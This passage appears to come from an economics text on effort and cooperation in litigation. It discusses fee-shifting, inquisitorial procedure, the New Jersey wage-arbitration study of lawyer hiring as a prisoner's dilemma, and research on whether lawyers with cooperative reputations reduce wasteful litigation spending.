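Fee-shifting also gives both sides more reason to settle, just as a harsher punishment gives players in a repeated contest more reason to keep effort low. At r = 0.5, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to trial widens from $45,000–$75,000 to $0–$120,000. The rule may therefore raise spending in the cases that reach trial while making trials less attractive.

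Under the one-way rule in American private antitrust suits, a winning plaintiff recovers lawyers' fees from the defendant, but a winning defendant recovers nothing. Wagener, in *Modeling the Effect of One-Way Fee Shifting*, argues that this often removes the defendant's ability to retaliate against burdensome discovery. In the earlier example, a retaliatory request would cost the plaintiff $20,000 to answer. If the plaintiff has an even chance of winning and recovering that money, the request adds $10,000 to each side's expected costs, so the midpoint of the settlement range doesn't move and the defendant loses a threat that might have kept the plaintiff's requests modest.

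Courts can also limit spending by relying less on the parties. In the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe, the judge does more of the investigating. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, treats the choice between inquisitorial and adversarial systems as a matter of degree. In the lottery example, each side would spend $15,000 instead of $30,000 if the parties' spending decided only half of the outcome and the judge's inquiry decided the other half. Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, contrasts Germany's cooperative civil procedure with American practice and suspects from his reading that American litigators are less cooperative than ever.

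### Who hires a lawyer in New Jersey

The best field data on effort in disputes concern a simpler decision, whether to hire a lawyer. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) covers 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The table shows how the results varied with who had a lawyer, and includes three sets of earlier results that Ashenfelter and colleagues compare with their own.

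| Result | Neither side had a lawyer | Only this side did | Only the opponent did | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey wage disputes won by the union | 59% | 81% | 29% | 55% |
| Dismissal grievances won by the union | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of claim awarded to the plaintiff, Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Custody awarded to the mother, California | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

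In New Jersey, unions won 22 percentage points more often when only they had a lawyer than when neither side did, and employers gained 30 points when only they had one. When both sides hired lawyers, the effects nearly cancelled. Fees of about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer were small compared with what was at stake. Ashenfelter and colleagues conclude that each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, although both would have saved money by agreeing not to.

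Lawyers might have taken the stronger cases. For the 620 disputes with data on both proposals, Ashenfelter and colleagues controlled for the average of the two proposals and for the year, and still found that a lawyer raised a side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They also argue that selection matters less in wage disputes, because a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable proposal. They cite field experiments on other kinds of dispute in which lawyers offered at random tended to help, but acknowledge that their data can't rule out selection. Selection is a greater worry in the custody cases, where the fathers who hire lawyers may be those who want custody.

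The Pittsburgh figures fit the prisoner's dilemma less well. When neither side has a lawyer, the plaintiff receives 60 per cent of the claim. A plaintiff who hires the only lawyer, for a third of the award, keeps about 55 per cent, and so should hire one only if the defendant does. The defendant is the one tempted to hire the only lawyer, since doing so cuts the award from 60 to 24 per cent of the claim.

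Towns and unions negotiate again whenever a contract expires, so repetition could have helped them to do without lawyers. But the share of New Jersey cases in which both sides had a lawyer rose from 44 per cent in 1978–1983 to 67 per cent in 1990–1995. By the end, each side was hiring a lawyer about 90 per cent of the time. In the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both sides hire lawyers, so the parties began below the equilibrium and moved towards it. Their early restraint may have been cooperation, or they may not yet have known how much a lawyer helped. Employers with more experience of arbitration hired lawyers more often, which fits the idea that the parties were learning, although the difference is only marginally significant.

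The low fees help to explain why restraint failed. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a union with the only lawyer could expect an extra 2.1 per cent in pay. Suppose it has 50 members and a permanent rise of 1 per cent is worth $2,500 to each. The lawyer then brings in about $265,000 for a fee of $5,000. Under a grim trigger, the union will keep an agreement to do without lawyers only if its discount factor from one dispute to the next is at least

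(265,000 − 5,000)/265,000 = 0.98.

When lawyers are cheap and effective, an agreement not to hire them is hard to keep, because the punishment for breaking it, having to pay for a lawyer in every later dispute, costs little.

Lawyers may have helped at first by correcting employers' over-optimism. In 1978–1983, employers with lawyers proposed pay rises about 0.6 percentage points closer to the union's figure than those without. Ashenfelter and colleagues found no such effect in later years, or for unions in any period.

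Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, objected to an earlier version of the study. They argued that neither side gains by hiring a lawyer first if the other can see this and respond in time, so a rule requiring early disclosure would be enough to protect both. Ashenfelter and colleagues reply in the 2013 version that proceedings often last a year or more, with long gaps between hearings, so the first side to hire gains a head start. They did not observe when the parties hired their lawyers, so they can't resolve the disagreement with their data.

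### Lawyers with a reputation to lose

Gilson and Mnookin argue that lawyers can help their clients keep their effort low in litigation. They imagine two people disputing $100, each with some information that would hurt their own case. If both disclose everything, each gets $50. If both hide what they can, each has to spend $15 forcing out some of the other's information and ends up with $35. If only one hides information, that person gets $70 and the other $15.

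Two companies that expected many such disputes with each other could sustain full disclosure at a discount factor of 20/35, or 0.57. But most people never sue the same opponent twice, and a single case has a foreseeable end. A contract doesn't solve the problem either. A judge can enforce an agreement to limit the number of witnesses the parties question before trial, but a promise to "conduct a lawsuit cooperatively" is of little use because a judge can rarely tell whether a party has hidden a document or made an unreasonable request.

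An experienced lawyer can often tell when opposing counsel has cheated on cooperation, even without proof that would satisfy a judge. Gilson and Mnookin therefore suggest that clients choose lawyers known for cooperating. Such lawyers can charge more, and would lose the extra income if word spread that they had cheated. Hiring one carries little risk at first, because each client can see whom the other has hired and can still change lawyers cheaply. Turning aggressive later is expensive, because it means paying a new lawyer to learn the case.

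Gilson and Mnookin found such a market among divorce lawyers in northern California. Members of an association of leading specialists consistently classified each other as cooperative or combative. The cooperative ones usually exchanged documents informally when they faced each other, and some turned away clients who wanted a fight. Gilson and Mnookin call this evidence only suggestive, since it comes from discussions with 20 lawyers and longer interviews with five. They heard that divorce practice was more combative in New York and Los Angeles, where lawyers are less likely to know each other. In large commercial cases, lawyers are more likely to mistake a legitimate objection for cheating and to retaliate.

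Lawyers can also collude against their clients, which can raise effort instead of lowering it. Two lawyers who charge by the hour may both gain by prolonging a case, and a client who relies on one of them to detect misconduct by the other may never find out about the collusion.

### Testing the idea

*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) tested part of the argument with 86 Harvard law students. Each chose a "lawyer" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on their behalf. One lawyer always cooperated, one always defected, and one followed a mixture that the student specified in advance. In one condition, the first choice was final. In the other, students who had chosen the cooperative lawyer could switch before play began if their opponent had chosen a different one.

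The chance to switch raised the share of students who chose the cooperative lawyer from 17.5 to 76.1 per cent. Croson and Mnookin also report that cooperative moves rose from 39.0 to 80.4 per cent, but the 80.4 per cent counts the students' original choices, before any of them switched. All nine students who then faced an uncooperative lawyer switched. After these switches, cooperation was about 64 per cent, still well above 39.0 per cent, and 26 of the 46 students were in pairs with two cooperative lawyers.

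The experiment shows that clients choose restraint when it carries almost no risk. It doesn't test whether real lawyers would stay cooperative, because the lawyers in the experiment were fixed strategies, with no income to protect and no client pressing them to cheat. As Croson and Mnookin note, the students also knew every lawyer's type for certain and could switch for free.

*Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (Johnston and Waldfogel, 2002) examines about 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania. Opposing litigants seldom met again, but their lawyers often did. After accounting for how quickly each lawyer usually worked, Johnston and Waldfogel found that cases between lawyers who met repeatedly ended sooner and were more likely to settle.

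The comparison resembles the one between partners and strangers in the laboratory, except that the lawyers were not paired at random. Lawyers who meet repeatedly may be handling routine claims that are easy to settle. Shorter cases probably cost less, but speed is not a measure of spending, and these results don't show whether effort fell below the one-shot equilibrium. Familiarity could also increase effort if a lawyer fights harder to reassure a client who knows that the two lawyers are old colleagues.

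### Advantages and duties

Unlike most lobbyists and research rivals, litigants can sign a binding settlement and seldom face new entrants. Until they settle, a judge can enforce specific limits on what each side does. Some parties also agree to limit effort before a dispute arises. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that some union contracts provide for "expedited arbitration" of certain grievances, a procedure that usually bans lawyers. The ban solves the New Jersey problem directly, because each side can easily see whether the other has brought a lawyer.

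Restraint between lawyers can conflict with their duty to clients, because a lawyer who protects a reputation for cooperation may have to give up a lawful tactic that would help the present client in order to benefit future ones. If a client told a cooperative lawyer halfway through a case to withhold an important document, and withholding it was legal, the lawyer could not simply refuse. The American professional rules that Gilson and Mnookin examined in 1994 gave the client a strong claim to decide strategy. One lawyer in this position said "en garde" to warn the opposing lawyer to stop relying on trust, but the warning may have breached the duty to keep the client's confidences. Withdrawing would have been safer, though the rules restricted that too.

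Gilson and Mnookin propose that the client agree at the start that the lawyer may withdraw if they later disagree about strategy. The client could still fight, but would have to pay another lawyer to do it.
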